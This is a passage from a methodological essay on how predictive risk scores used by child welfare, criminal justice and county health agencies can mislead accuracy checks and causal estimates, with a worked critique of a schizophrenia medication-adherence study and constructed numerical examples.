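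Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make the assumptions explicit and calculate a range. With no assumptions, the risk in the constructed case could be between 12% and 52%, since anything from none to all of the 40 detained defendants might have missed their hearing. If we assume that the detained defendants' risk is between 20% and 50%, the range narrows to between 20% and 32%. The same method gives ranges for measures of accuracy, such as the share of true cases that a score catches. The researchers also calculate how large the unobserved differences would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They applied this calculation to an Australian bank's credit score, which seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes.

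Child welfare scores have this problem because a county rarely removes a child from a home it has not investigated. The jail score in the schizophrenia study could have it too. If police take a patient in crisis to a hospital, the county records no booking, and a high jail score counts as a mistake in the check even if the patient would otherwise have gone to jail. The study's combined outcome avoids part of the problem because it also counts involuntary hospitalization.

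### When staff act on the score

Once officials see a score, they may change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 40 of every 100 children with a certain score would enter foster care without extra help, and a county that sees the score offers their families help that prevents 10 of those placements. A later check would find a placement rate of 30%, making the score look too high even though it correctly predicted the risk without that help. A high score may also make an investigator more willing to remove a child, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction.

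How serious this feedback is depends on how much staff respond to the scores. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 children reported to child protection in one of Colorado's largest counties. For a random half of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of those cases.

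The overall rate of investigation did not change, and the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Discussion notes suggest that a summary of the family's history let them concentrate on the current allegation. Yet hospital visits for injuries fell by 29%, from an average of 0.21 per child to 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a reduction of about 6% to one of about 51%. After registering their plan, the researchers decided to base this result on children referred in the trial's first year, though they report similar findings for the full sample. There was no evidence that removals, the event the score predicts, became less common. Feedback in this county may therefore have affected a check of the score against injuries more than a check against removals.

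Other studies have found smaller responses. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The teams had scores for some of these referrals. The study found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away as a product of old history.

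Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where morning teams could see scores and afternoon teams could not. They report that the scores led teams to pursue fewer low-risk referrals, made no difference to high-risk ones and had less effect over time. This evidence is weak because the abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the launch, but they later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made that design impossible. In the 12,243 records from after the launch, morning teams pursued 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, so the reported reduction depends on which records the analysis includes.

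The same data offer weak evidence that using the score affects removals, the outcome it predicts. The county removed 2.1% of children within 720 days when a team had used the score and 1.7% when it had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and teams chose when to use the score, so the children may have differed from the start.

Studies of more places also find modest effects. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used data from 121 counties and found that adopting risk tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by around 1%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Allegheny County, however, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the AFST narrowed the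 gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. Current versions of the AFST predict removal, so for at least some children the tool has changed whether the outcome it predicts occurs.

Feedback probably distorts most accuracy checks only slightly when staff are free to ignore the score. It could distort them more where a high score triggers an investigation or a service by default. Researchers can reduce this distortion by checking the score's accuracy in a period before staff could see it, or among families whose scores a trial hid from staff.

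### Comparing scores with hospital records

An agency's own records cannot fully show whether its score measures danger to children or only how closely the agency watches their families. A family that the county watches closely may have both a high score and a high chance of having a child removed, regardless of what happens at home. Hospital records provide a more independent test. In 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared Allegheny County's scores with children's hospital visits for injuries, and Grimon and Mills made a similar comparison in Colorado using records that the tool's developers never had.

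Among the Colorado children whose scores were hidden from staff, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern held across racial groups, for boys and girls, and for richer and poorer families. This is good evidence that the score reflects something about the children's safety as well as the county's practices.

Another of their results weakens the case for using the score as a proxy. Children with above-median scores visited emergency rooms more often than the others over most of the period, but around the time of the referral, visits by lower-scoring children rose to about the same level. Like the AFST, the score leaves out the current allegation, so it largely misses a sudden crisis. A researcher comparing children at the moment of referral would treat some of them as low-risk when they were not. The schizophrenia study could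 have the same problem if patients stop taking their medication during a rapid decline that does not yet appear in the county's files.

Grimon and Mills also checked whether injury visits fell because there were fewer injuries or because parents who feared another report avoided hospitals. If parents had been avoiding hospitals, visits for cancer and COVID-19 should have fallen too, and they did not. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a change in cancer visits would point to a change in how families use hospitals. Grimon and Mills took the cancer comparison from the 2020 Allegheny study.

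### Testing whether a score predicts something else

A score can also predict an unintended characteristic just as well as it predicts its intended outcome. Psychologists test for this problem when they check whether a depression questionnaire really measures anxiety, and they say a questionnaire without the problem has discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test and applies it to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida.

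The intended outcome was rearrest within two years, which is a biased measure of crime. The unintended outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Coston's test first converts the score into a separate, calibrated probability for each outcome. It then measures how far each person's probabilities are from the truth and checks whether the errors are reliably smaller for rearrest than for the unintended outcome.

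COMPAS did not pass the test for race or age. The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025, and the p-value for age was close to 1. Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, because either a small sample or a bad score could cause it. The data also exclude detained defendants, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

The age result has another weakness, because calibrated errors are smaller for rarer characteristics even when a score is worthless. Once calibrated, a worthless score gives everyone the average probability, so its mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a characteristic that 20% of people have and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one that half have. Far fewer of the Broward defendants were under 25 than were rearrested, so COMPAS could fail the test against age for this reason alone. The same thing probably happened in Coston's other example,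 a model of law school grades. It appeared to predict race better than any measure of success for 91% of applicants, but 93% of the applicants in the data were white.

The AUCs do not have this weakness because they do not depend on how common a characteristic is. By this measure, COMPAS scores appear to be about as closely related to youth as to rearrest. This is plausible because models using only age and prior offences predict rearrest about as well as more complex ones.

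Noroozizadeh and colleagues adjusted for demographics and earlier adherence as well as the county scores, so the AUC of each score on its own probably overstates what the score added. For example, if the jail score's AUC of 0.88 is high largely because young men are more likely to go to jail, the study had already adjusted for that part by including demographics. A more informative check would compare how well the other covariates predict the outcome with and without the scores.

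## Why the estimate changes when the score is removed

Noroozizadeh and colleagues reran the analysis without the county's five scores, keeping the other covariates (an ablation). They compared the estimated effects, but not the accuracy of the predictions. Without the scores, the estimated harm of going without medication grew, and in some models it more than doubled. They concluded that adjusting for the scores had removed confounding, but the same change would appear if it had removed part of the real effect.

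### Estimates without the scores

The table shows the results for two of the methods, in months.

| | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal survival forest, with scores | −3.05 | −2.83 | −1.61 | +0.35 |
| Causal survival forest, without scores | −7.82 | −5.19 | −2.83 | −1.56 |
| Random survival forest T-learner, with scores | −2.32 | −2.15 | −1.47 | +0.10 |
| Random survival forest T-learner, without scores | −5.92 | −5.21 | −3.85 | −2.24 |

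The Cox T-learner changed less, from −3.52 to −5.43 at 3 months. The paper describes the pattern as consistent across all models, but four of DeepHit's five estimates at 12 months moved in the opposite direction. DeepHit predicted so poorly that this exception is only weak evidence against the pattern.

Without the scores, the causal survival forest's 3-month estimate is almost the same as the raw gap of 7.91 months. In that model, demographics and earlier adherence apparently removed very little confounding, and the scores accounted for nearly all of the adjustment. The random survival forest gave −5.92 with the same covariates, so the scores' apparent contribution differs between the two models.

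Some measures of effect, such as hazard ratios, can change when a researcher adds a covariate even if there is no confounding. A difference in average event-free months does not, so the change in the estimate when the score is removed must have another cause.

### How much confounding the scores would have to remove

The published figures allow a simple calculation that the paper does not include. Suppose the scores removed a share f of the confounding left by the other covariates. For the causal survival forest at 3 months, that share was worth 4.77 months, so the confounding totalled 4.77/f, and

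corrected effect = −7.82 + 4.77/f.

The published estimate of −3.05 months is right if the scores removed all of the bias (f = 1), but the corrected effect is zero if they removed only 61% of it (f = 0.61). The table gives the corrected effect in months for three models.

| Share of confounding removed | Causal survival forest | Random survival forest T-learner | Cox T-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
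| 100% | −3.0 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| 80% | −1.9 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 60% | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 40% | +4.1 | +3.1 | −0.7 |
| Share at which the effect is zero | 61% | 61% | 35% |

The break-even share is higher for some other methods, such as 76% for the random survival forest's S-learner.

The Cox result may not be the most robust, although it looks that way. All three models used the same patients and scores, but Cox regression assumes that the scores multiply the risk by a constant factor. If they do not, the Cox model will have made poorer use of them. Its estimate would then change less when the scores are removed, and its true f would be lower too.

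The calculation assumes that all the confounding exaggerates the harm. If the scores miss confounding that makes the harm look smaller, for example because patients who feel well stop taking their medication, the true effect could be larger than the published one.

### Judging hidden confounders by observed ones

Nobody outside the county can observe f, but economists have methods for judging which values are plausible. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States improve their pupils' prospects. After adjustment for observed characteristics, attending one appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 8 percentage points and of going to a four-year college by 15. They calculated that, to explain these differences completely, unobserved characteristics would have to be related to school choice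 3.55 times as strongly as observed ones for graduation and 1.43 times as strongly for college. They considered both unlikely. If the two relationships were equally strong, the effect would be 5 points on graduation and only 2 or 3 on college.

A crude version of this ratio for the schizophrenia study divides the remaining estimate by the amount the scores removed. For the causal survival forest, the ratio is 3.05/4.77, or 0.64, so hidden confounding about two thirds as large as the confounding the scores removed would explain the whole remaining estimate. For the Cox T-learner, the ratio is 1.85. These ratios are not directly comparable with the ones for Catholic schools, which also account for how well the observed characteristics predict the outcome.

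Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, explains why a change in an estimate is informative only when compared with the change in R², the share of the outcome's variance that the analysis explains. Suppose two unrelated kinds of ability affect both education and wages, and one varies much more between people than the other. A researcher who observes only the kind that varies less will find that adjusting for it hardly changes the estimated return to education. The estimate appears stable because the observed ability explains little of the variation in wages, but most of the bias remains.

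In the simplest version of Oster's method, which assumes that observed and unobserved characteristics are equally related to treatment, this gives a value for f:

f = (R²with − R²without) / (R²max − R²without).

Here R²max is the share of variance that an analysis with every relevant characteristic would explain. In a constructed example, the scores raise R² from 0.10 to 0.20 and R²max is 0.26, so f is 0.10/0.16 = 0.625 and the causal survival forest's corrected effect is −0.2 months. If the scores had raised R² from 0.05 to 0.20, f would be 0.71 and the corrected effect −1.1 months. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not report how well their models predict without the scores, so readers cannot do this calculation with real figures.

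The R²max in the example is 1.3 times the R² with the scores. Oster proposed this multiple because at least 90% of results from a sample of randomised studies would pass the test at that level. Only about 45% of the non-randomised results Oster examined passed it. In the 2016 manuscript of the paper, Oster also tested the method on survey data about education and wages by hiding some of the covariates. The method's range contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the confidence intervals from ordinary adjustment. According to Oster, this test may undervalue the method because it kept covariates at random, whereas researchers usually start with the most important ones.

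Both methods use observed characteristics as a guide to the missing ones. To justify this, Altonji and colleagues treat the observed characteristics as a random selection from everything that matters, and assume there are so many that none dominates. They consider this no more objectionable than the usual assumption that there is no hidden confounding. But county records are far from a random selection, because they mostly omit reasons for stopping medication, such as side effects and stigma. These reasons could affect refills more than anything in the records does.

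A third approach, by Cinelli and Hazlett, does not require this assumption. It asks how much of the variation left over by the other covariates a hidden confounder would have to explain. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes their "robustness value", which is the smallest such share that would reduce the estimate to zero if it were the same for treatment and outcome. In a linear regression it is

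½(√(q⁴ + 4q²) − q²), where q = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

and t is the estimate divided by its standard error. In a constructed study with t = 3 and 5,900 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is about 4%. A confounder whose correlation with both treatment and outcome was only about 0.2, after adjustment for everything else, would be enough to eliminate the effect. The schizophrenia study's margins reflect repeated fitting to the same patients and cannot serve as standard errors, so its robustness value is unknown.

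Researchers often judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with an observed one such as age. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that this comparison cannot rule out omitted confounders, and *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that bias from observed variables may not be informative about bias from unobserved ones. The comparison is also ambiguous. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of observed and unobserved variables, and each leads to a different check. Somebody who knows the patients has to judge directly how large the bias could be, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says is usually unavoidable. In Allegheny County, psychiatrists could probably guess f better than statisticians could.

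### Over-adjustment can produce the same change

All of these calculations assume that controlling for the scores removed only confounding. If the treatment changed the scores, controlling for them may also have removed part of its effect, a problem called over-adjustment.

In a constructed example with no confounding, missing medication brings events forward by 4 months. Crises that send unmedicated patients to an emergency department account for 2.5 of those months. The visits enter the county's records and raise the patients' scores. A researcher who adjusts for the scores compares unmedicated patients with medicated patients who have had equally serious crises, and finds an effect of only 1.5 months. Removing the scores changes the estimate from −1.5 to −4. Someone who attributed this change to confounding would conclude that −4 was exaggerated, but it is the true effect. The break-even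 formula would give a share of 63%, close to the real study's 61%.

*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that a confounder and a variable that carries part of the effect are statistically identical, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Researchers can distinguish them only if they know what causes what.

*Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) gives an example from about 10 million US births. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as babies whose mothers did not. After adjustment for birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. Smoking slows a baby's growth, so the adjustment may have removed part of smoking's effect from the estimate, and the drop does not by itself show that birth weight was confounding the comparison.

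Birth weight is an imperfect sign of how well the baby developed, just as a risk score is an imperfect sign of a crisis. Schisterman and colleagues show that adjusting for such a sign removes only part of the effect. If the treatment works entirely through an unmeasured step U, and the sign M equals k·U plus an error, the share of the effect that remains is

1 / (1 + k²),

where U (for a given treatment) and the error in M both have a variance of 1. With k = 1, half the effect remains. A noisy score therefore causes less over-adjustment than an accurate one, although it also removes less confounding.

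Over-adjustment can also make an effect look larger instead of smaller. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a study in which education raised the risk of breast cancer overall but lowered it by discouraging smoking. The correct difference in risk was 2 percentage points, and adjusting for smoking inflated the estimate to 13. Something similar could happen with antipsychotics, which can cause weight gain and diabetes. Stopping them might eventually improve a patient's physical health, and adjusting for that improvement would exaggerate the harm of stopping. One month is probably too short for this to matter much.

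### When a score does both

Adjusting for the scores may have removed both some confounding and some of the real effect, and the break-even formula can allow for both. The next table shows the corrected effect, in months, for the causal survival forest at 3 months, depending on how much of the 4.77-month change was over-adjustment.

| Part of the change due to over-adjustment | Scores removed all confounding | 80% of it | 60% of it |
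|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| A quarter | −4.2 | −3.3 | −1.9 |
| Half | −5.4 | −4.8 | −3.8 |

Over-adjustment and the remaining confounding bias the estimate in opposite directions, so they could cancel out. If a quarter of the change is due to over-adjustment and 80% of the confounding is removed, the corrected effect is close to the published −3.05. The ablation is consistent with every number in the table.

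Comparing patients with equal scores can also introduce collider bias when something other than the treatment causes crises. For example, a patient may end up in an emergency department after missing medication or after losing their home. Among patients with equally high scores, those who took their medication are more likely to have lost their home. If homelessness also leads to jail, this raises the jail rate among the medicated patients and makes missing medication look less harmful than it is.

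In *To adjust or not to adjust?*, Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021) calculate the combined result of all three problems in a linear model. In their numerical example, the true effect is 0.28. The estimate is 0.42 without adjusting for a variable measured after the treatment began and 0.03 with that adjustment, so adjusting increases the error from 0.14 to 0.25.

In other settings, adjusting is clearly better. Groenwold and colleagues' second example is a study of blood sugar and blood pressure in which body mass index was measured only once, two months after the blood sugar test. Body mass index affects both, but blood sugar could also have affected body mass index during those two months. They tried 100,000 combinations of plausible strengths for these relationships, and adjusting gave the smaller bias in 83% of them. A late measurement can still be useful if it mostly reflects conditions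 before the treatment. The county's scores probably do, since they draw on years of records and can include at most a few weeks of the treatment's consequences.

### Which records came first

At the 3-month snapshot, the treatment and the scores both come from month 3, and the paper does not give the date of the last record used to calculate the scores.

Suppose a patient's supply runs out on the 5th of month 3 and the patient goes to an emergency department on the 20th. If the county calculates that month's score from records through month 2, the visit cannot affect the score. If the county includes claims from month 3, the visit may raise the score, and adjusting for the score would remove part of the effect.

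A record from the same month can also be a confounder. A patient who voluntarily enters a hospital on the 2nd and stays for three weeks may receive medication there and not refill a prescription, so the stay causes a gap in the refill data. With monthly data, a researcher cannot distinguish this patient from one whose gap led to the hospital stay.

The study's design limits over-adjustment. The snapshot includes only patients who had not been jailed or involuntarily hospitalized since their first prescription, so those events cannot have raised the score during that time. Emergency visits, voluntary hospital stays, shelter stays and non-fatal overdoses still could, but a gap in medication had at most a month to cause one of these. For over-adjustment to explain the whole change in the causal survival forest's estimate, crises within that month would have to account for 4.8 of the 7.8 months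 lost. This seems implausible, so most of the change is probably due to confounding.

Earlier records can be confounders. Suppose that missed medication in month 1 led to an emergency visit in month 2. The visit cannot result from what the patient did in month 3, but it may affect both whether they refill their prescription that month and how soon they have an event. The researchers were therefore right to adjust for the visit when estimating the effect of the month 3 refill alone.

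The same visit is part of the harm when estimating the effect of going without medication since month 1, so adjusting for it is a mistake. This second question is closer to what a county needs to know before paying for a long-term adherence programme. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention marginal structural models, which are designed for this situation. These models weight patients by how likely their treatment was in each month, given their records at the time, instead of comparing patients with the same later records.

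Altonji and colleagues handled a similar problem cautiously by leaving pupils' and parents' expectations about education out of their analysis, because a Catholic school might have influenced those expectations.

### Inputs that affect only the treatment

Some records could make the remaining confounding worse. Suppose that Z is the distance to a patient's pharmacy, which affects refills but has no other connection to jail or illness, and that U is an unmeasured confounder unrelated to Z:

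A = cU + dZ + noise

Y = τA + bU + noise,

where A, U and Z have a variance of 1. Ignoring both U and Z gives a bias of bc. Adjusting for Z removes the variation in treatment that came from distance, which had nothing to do with illness. The variance of the treatment falls to 1 − d², while its covariance with U is still c, so the bias becomes

bc / (1 − d²).

The bias grows by a third when d = 0.5 and almost doubles when d = 0.7. This is called bias amplification, and Smit and colleagues list adjusting for such a variable as a type of over-adjustment.

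The county scores probably do little to amplify the bias. Distance to a pharmacy would help predict deaths or jail bookings only through missed medication, so it would receive little weight in the scores. Removing the scores also increased the estimated harm, which would have shrunk if they had mainly amplified the bias.

Pharmacy claims would be a more serious concern if the county used them as inputs to the score, because past refills probably predict current ones well. But the study already adjusts for earlier adherence directly, both with and without the scores. If that history explains half the variation in this month's adherence, the bias from a sudden decline unrelated to the history is twice as large in both analyses as it would be without that adjustment. Dropping the history would be risky, because whatever made patients miss medication in the past may also affect their outcomes.

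### What dated inputs would settle

As a check, the researchers could use their existing data to adjust for month 2's scores instead of month 3's. If the causal survival forest's estimate stayed near −3, records from month 3 would matter little and could not have caused much over-adjustment. If it moved a long way towards −7.8, the older scores might have avoided over-adjustment, or they might have missed a recent decline that was a real confounder.

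The county could reduce this uncertainty by stating the date of the latest record used in each score. If every record predates the month of treatment, the score cannot cause over-adjustment for that month's treatment. Otherwise, the county could calculate a second set of scores using only records from before the first day of the month, and also report whether each later hospital stay began before or after the patient's supply ran out. It could do all of this without releasing the records. The results would show how much of the change in the estimate could be due to over-adjustment, although f would still be a matter of judgement.

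Randomised trials offer another test, because they have no confounding for a score to remove. Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues (2026) used trials this way in *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* to check a proxy for cancer patients' unrecorded health. They inferred the proxy from how long each patient survived compared with similar patients. In two trials, adjusting for it changed the log hazard ratio by only about 0.08 on average. In three non-randomised datasets, the adjustment brought the estimates closer to trial results in all nine comparisons.

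Allegheny County's planned trial of payments for long-acting injections could provide a similar check on its risk scores. Adjusting for scores calculated before the random assignment should change the estimated effect of the payments only by chance. If adjusting for scores calculated a few months later made the estimated effect much smaller, the likely reason would be that the payments had already changed the records used to calculate those scores.

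## Errors and biases in records the analyst cannot see

A risk score can be wrong because software or staff process the records badly, because the files cover some people better than others, because officials record the same behaviour differently for different people, or because the label is a biased measure of what the agency cares about. An analyst who has only the scores may notice bad processing or thin coverage. Biased recording and biased labels are much harder to notice because the data available to check the scores usually contain the same bias.

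### Processing errors

After Allegheny County introduced the AFST, it discovered that hotline staff had been seeing some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) attributes the errors to live database queries that wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with earlier referrals as having none. Other inputs changed later for ordinary reasons, such as the county learning that somebody else was the alleged perpetrator.

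Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but the errors were not random. A false zero matters only for families that have records, because it hides their history. Errors of this kind therefore mainly affect families with long histories and probably tend to make them look safer than they are.

Hotline staff often made up for the errors. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county accepted more than half of the referrals with underestimated scores for services, and 15% of the rest. Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They ordered investigations for 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly flagged for investigation by default, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

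A researcher who had only the displayed scores, without the caller's account or the family's file, would have compared families whose scores were too low with families correctly scored between 11 and 15.

The researcher would also need to know whether the county had supplied the displayed scores, which contain the errors, or recalculated ones. Recalculated scores avoid the errors, but the county calculates them from its current database, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a minority of the inputs may have changed since the call. A recalculated score can therefore include information from after the treatment, which could cause over-adjustment.

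PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool, had errors at several stages. It sorts prisoners into four risk levels, and only those at the two lower levels can receive credits towards early release. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports the first errors, which independent consultants found. The developers meant to count completed programmes, but their data counted participation, and each day in a prison industry job counted as another completed work programme. The scoring sheet also contained typing errors, one of which doubled the points women received for criminal history on the scale for violent reoffending.

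The next edition, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), describes a larger problem with scoring by hand. The Bureau of Prisons used a computer program to recalculate the risk level of everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. More than 20% of the results differed from the levels staff had recorded. Staff had entered only the final level in the database, so the Bureau had to collect paper files to find out why the results differed.

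Correcting the developers' data changed 37 of the tool's 60 weights. The consultants estimated that the new weights would move 5,130 men, or 4.2%, across the eligibility cutoff for credits, with 2,337 entering the higher-risk group and 2,793 leaving it. A year later, WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) put the number of people in the wrong category at 14,000.

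An accuracy check would not have revealed any of this. The AUCs of the tool's four scales were 0.77 to 0.79 before the correction and 0.75 to 0.79 after it, although the later figures also cover people released in other years. Wrong weights can have little effect on an AUC because many items overlap and can make up for one another. Mistakes in hand scoring could not have lowered the AUC because the developers calculated it from the Bureau's database, not from the levels staff recorded.

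An error rate of 20% is serious for a researcher who uses the recorded level as a covariate. If there were only two levels, equally common, and the errors were random, the correlation between recorded and correct levels would be 0.6 and the reliability 0.36. PATTERN has four levels, and confusing neighbouring ones lowers the correlation less, so its reliability is probably higher. But the Bureau found that mistakes were more common in the items on misconduct and programmes, which are the items a prison programme is most likely to affect. A researcher evaluating such a programme therefore could not assume that the errors were unrelated to the treatment.

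Scores collected over several years can reveal some processing errors. If the mix of risk levels had changed abruptly when the Bureau automated PATTERN in August 2021, while the prison population stayed the same, an analyst could have inferred an error before or after the change. A broken database query might similarly produce a sudden excess of low scores. Weights that were wrong from the start don't cause such shifts, and neither do mistakes about individual prisoners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites investigative reporting on cases in which record-keeping errors contributed to parole denials for prisoners who had made substantial progress.

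### Uneven coverage

People who use public services leave more records with a county than people who pay for private ones. Allegheny County's files, for example, lack the health records of many privately insured patients.

Between August 2016 and December 2017, the AFST displayed no score for 7.5% of referrals because the county had too little information, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. An analyst would notice these missing scores, but could not tell from a low score whether it was based on thin records or on full records of an uneventful life.

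Legal rules can also leave gaps. Pennsylvania separates referrals that allege abuse, which a county must investigate, from the rest, which mostly allege neglect. When Rittenhouse and colleagues obtained Allegheny County's data, the neglect referrals went back to 2010, but the county had expunged the abuse referrals from before 2015 under its former practice. A family accused of abuse in 2012 may therefore have no record in those files, unlike a family accused of neglect that year. Since a change in the law in 2018, counties have been able to keep records that the state deletes.

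When records cover one group better than another, the same low score can correspond to different levels of risk. In a constructed example, half of publicly insured patients and half of privately insured patients are severely ill. The county's records identify 90% of the severely ill patients in the public group but only 30% in the private group. All other patients, severely ill or not, get a low score. Among patients with a low score, 9% of the publicly insured are severely ill (5 of every 55), compared with 41% of the privately insured (35 of every 85).

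If a researcher estimates the effect of missed medication separately for each group, the scores will remove more confounding from one estimate than from the other. The next table also uses invented numbers. It applies the formula for remaining bias, assuming that confounding initially exaggerates the harm by 4 months in both groups and that the correlation between treatment and confounder is 0.5.

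| | Public insurance | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of bias left after adjustment | 25% | 67% |
| Bias left, in months | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Estimated loss if the true loss is 2 months | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Missing medication is equally harmful in both groups, but privately insured patients appear to lose 1.7 months more because of it. A county that believed this difference was real might direct its adherence programme to the wrong people.

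Differences in the scores' reliability between groups can also hide a real difference in outcomes. If the true loss were 3.7 months for the publicly insured and 2.0 months for the privately insured, the estimate for both groups would be 4.7 months. The estimates in the schizophrenia study hardly varied between types of medication, but this suggests similar effects only if the scores were about equally reliable for patients on each type.

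An analyst who knows which patients have private insurance can check for this problem by measuring calibration in each group. If the county's files miss much of the private group's illness, those patients will have more events than their scores predict. The check works best with an outcome such as death, which officials record regardless of insurer. It works badly with an outcome taken from the same incomplete files, because the missing illnesses and missing outcomes can cancel out. Without the insurance variable, the analyst can measure calibration only for the two groups combined.

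### Biased recording

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of its child welfare referrals involve a Black child. Some of this difference probably reflects greater danger to Black children. Poverty makes maltreatment more likely, and the national gap between Black and white children in confirmed abuse is similar to the gaps in infant mortality and premature birth, which do not depend on child welfare workers' decisions.

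Some of the racial disparity in child welfare records probably reflects the people who report and investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several older studies suggesting that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black, and to miss it if the child was white. They also estimate that, before Allegheny County adopted the AFST, referrals of Black children were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals of white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

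Each investigation adds to a family's file, and past contact with the agency is one of the tool's inputs. Two families that treat their children equally well can have different scores because hotline staff once investigated only one of them.

Policing can produce the same result. In a constructed example, two neighbourhoods each have 500 residents, 30% of whom commit an offence in a given year. The police arrest 60% of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other, so the arrest rates are 18% and 6%. A score built from past arrests would mostly reflect where a person lives. If it gave everyone their neighbourhood's arrest rate, it would be perfectly calibrated for arrests and predict them with an AUC of 0.64, but its AUC for offending would be 0.50, no better than chance.

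For some research questions, a risk score that reflects heavy policing does no harm. In a study of whether missed medication refills lead to jail bookings, for example, heavy policing makes a booking more likely. If the heavily policed neighbourhood also has fewer pharmacies, so that its residents miss more refills, policing is a confounder, and adjusting for a score that reflects it helps to remove the bias.

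Errors in the unseen records become a problem when the researcher needs the score to measure illness or behaviour. A jail score of 0.12 could belong to someone with a 20% chance of offending where the police catch 60% of offenders, or to someone with a 60% chance where they catch 20%. A researcher who adjusts for this score in a study of deaths would treat the two people as alike, although their lives may be very different. The jail score in the schizophrenia study has to measure illness or behaviour as well as predict jail bookings, because the study also counts deaths and involuntary hospitalizations.

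Past enforcement predicts future enforcement, so biased records can raise a score's AUC. As with child welfare scores, researchers could detect the bias only by testing the score against an outcome from outside the agency's records.

### A biased label

A biased label can do more damage than a biased input, because developers fit the whole model to predict the label. The AFST now predicts removal from home. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research by Baron and colleagues in Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny County's removals were biased in a similar way, a model could learn the bias from inputs that differ between Black and white families, even if race was not an input. This problem is separate from selective labels.

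Many criminal justice tools predict rearrest. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates are often unequal between groups. Return to prison is also an unreliable label, because courts are slow and a person may go back for a crime committed before the first sentence. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has a stricter label that applies only if a person enters prison to serve a sentence for a new crime within five years of release. Applying that rule by hand takes so long that staff rarely update the training data.

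Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules and used it to label 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the existing tool was trained on. Among people released in 2019, the existing tool missed 84% of those who returned to prison. The researchers' first models, trained on the new labels, missed 17% but wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not return, compared with 5% for the existing tool. The new models were better overall, although part of the drop in missed cases came from flagging more people.

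When a label is biased, giving the model more information can make the score worse. In another constructed example, half of 1,000 people have a history of offending, and half live in a heavily policed neighbourhood while the rest live in a lightly policed one. In both neighbourhoods, 40% of people with a history and 20% of people without one go on to offend. The police catch 60% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the lightly policed one.

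| Inputs to the score | AUC for arrest | AUC for offending |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| History and neighbourhood | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Developers who looked only at arrests would add neighbourhood to the score, because it clearly improves the prediction. But the new score ranks people in the heavily policed area who have no history (12% arrest risk) above people in the other area who have one (8%), even though the second group is twice as likely to offend.

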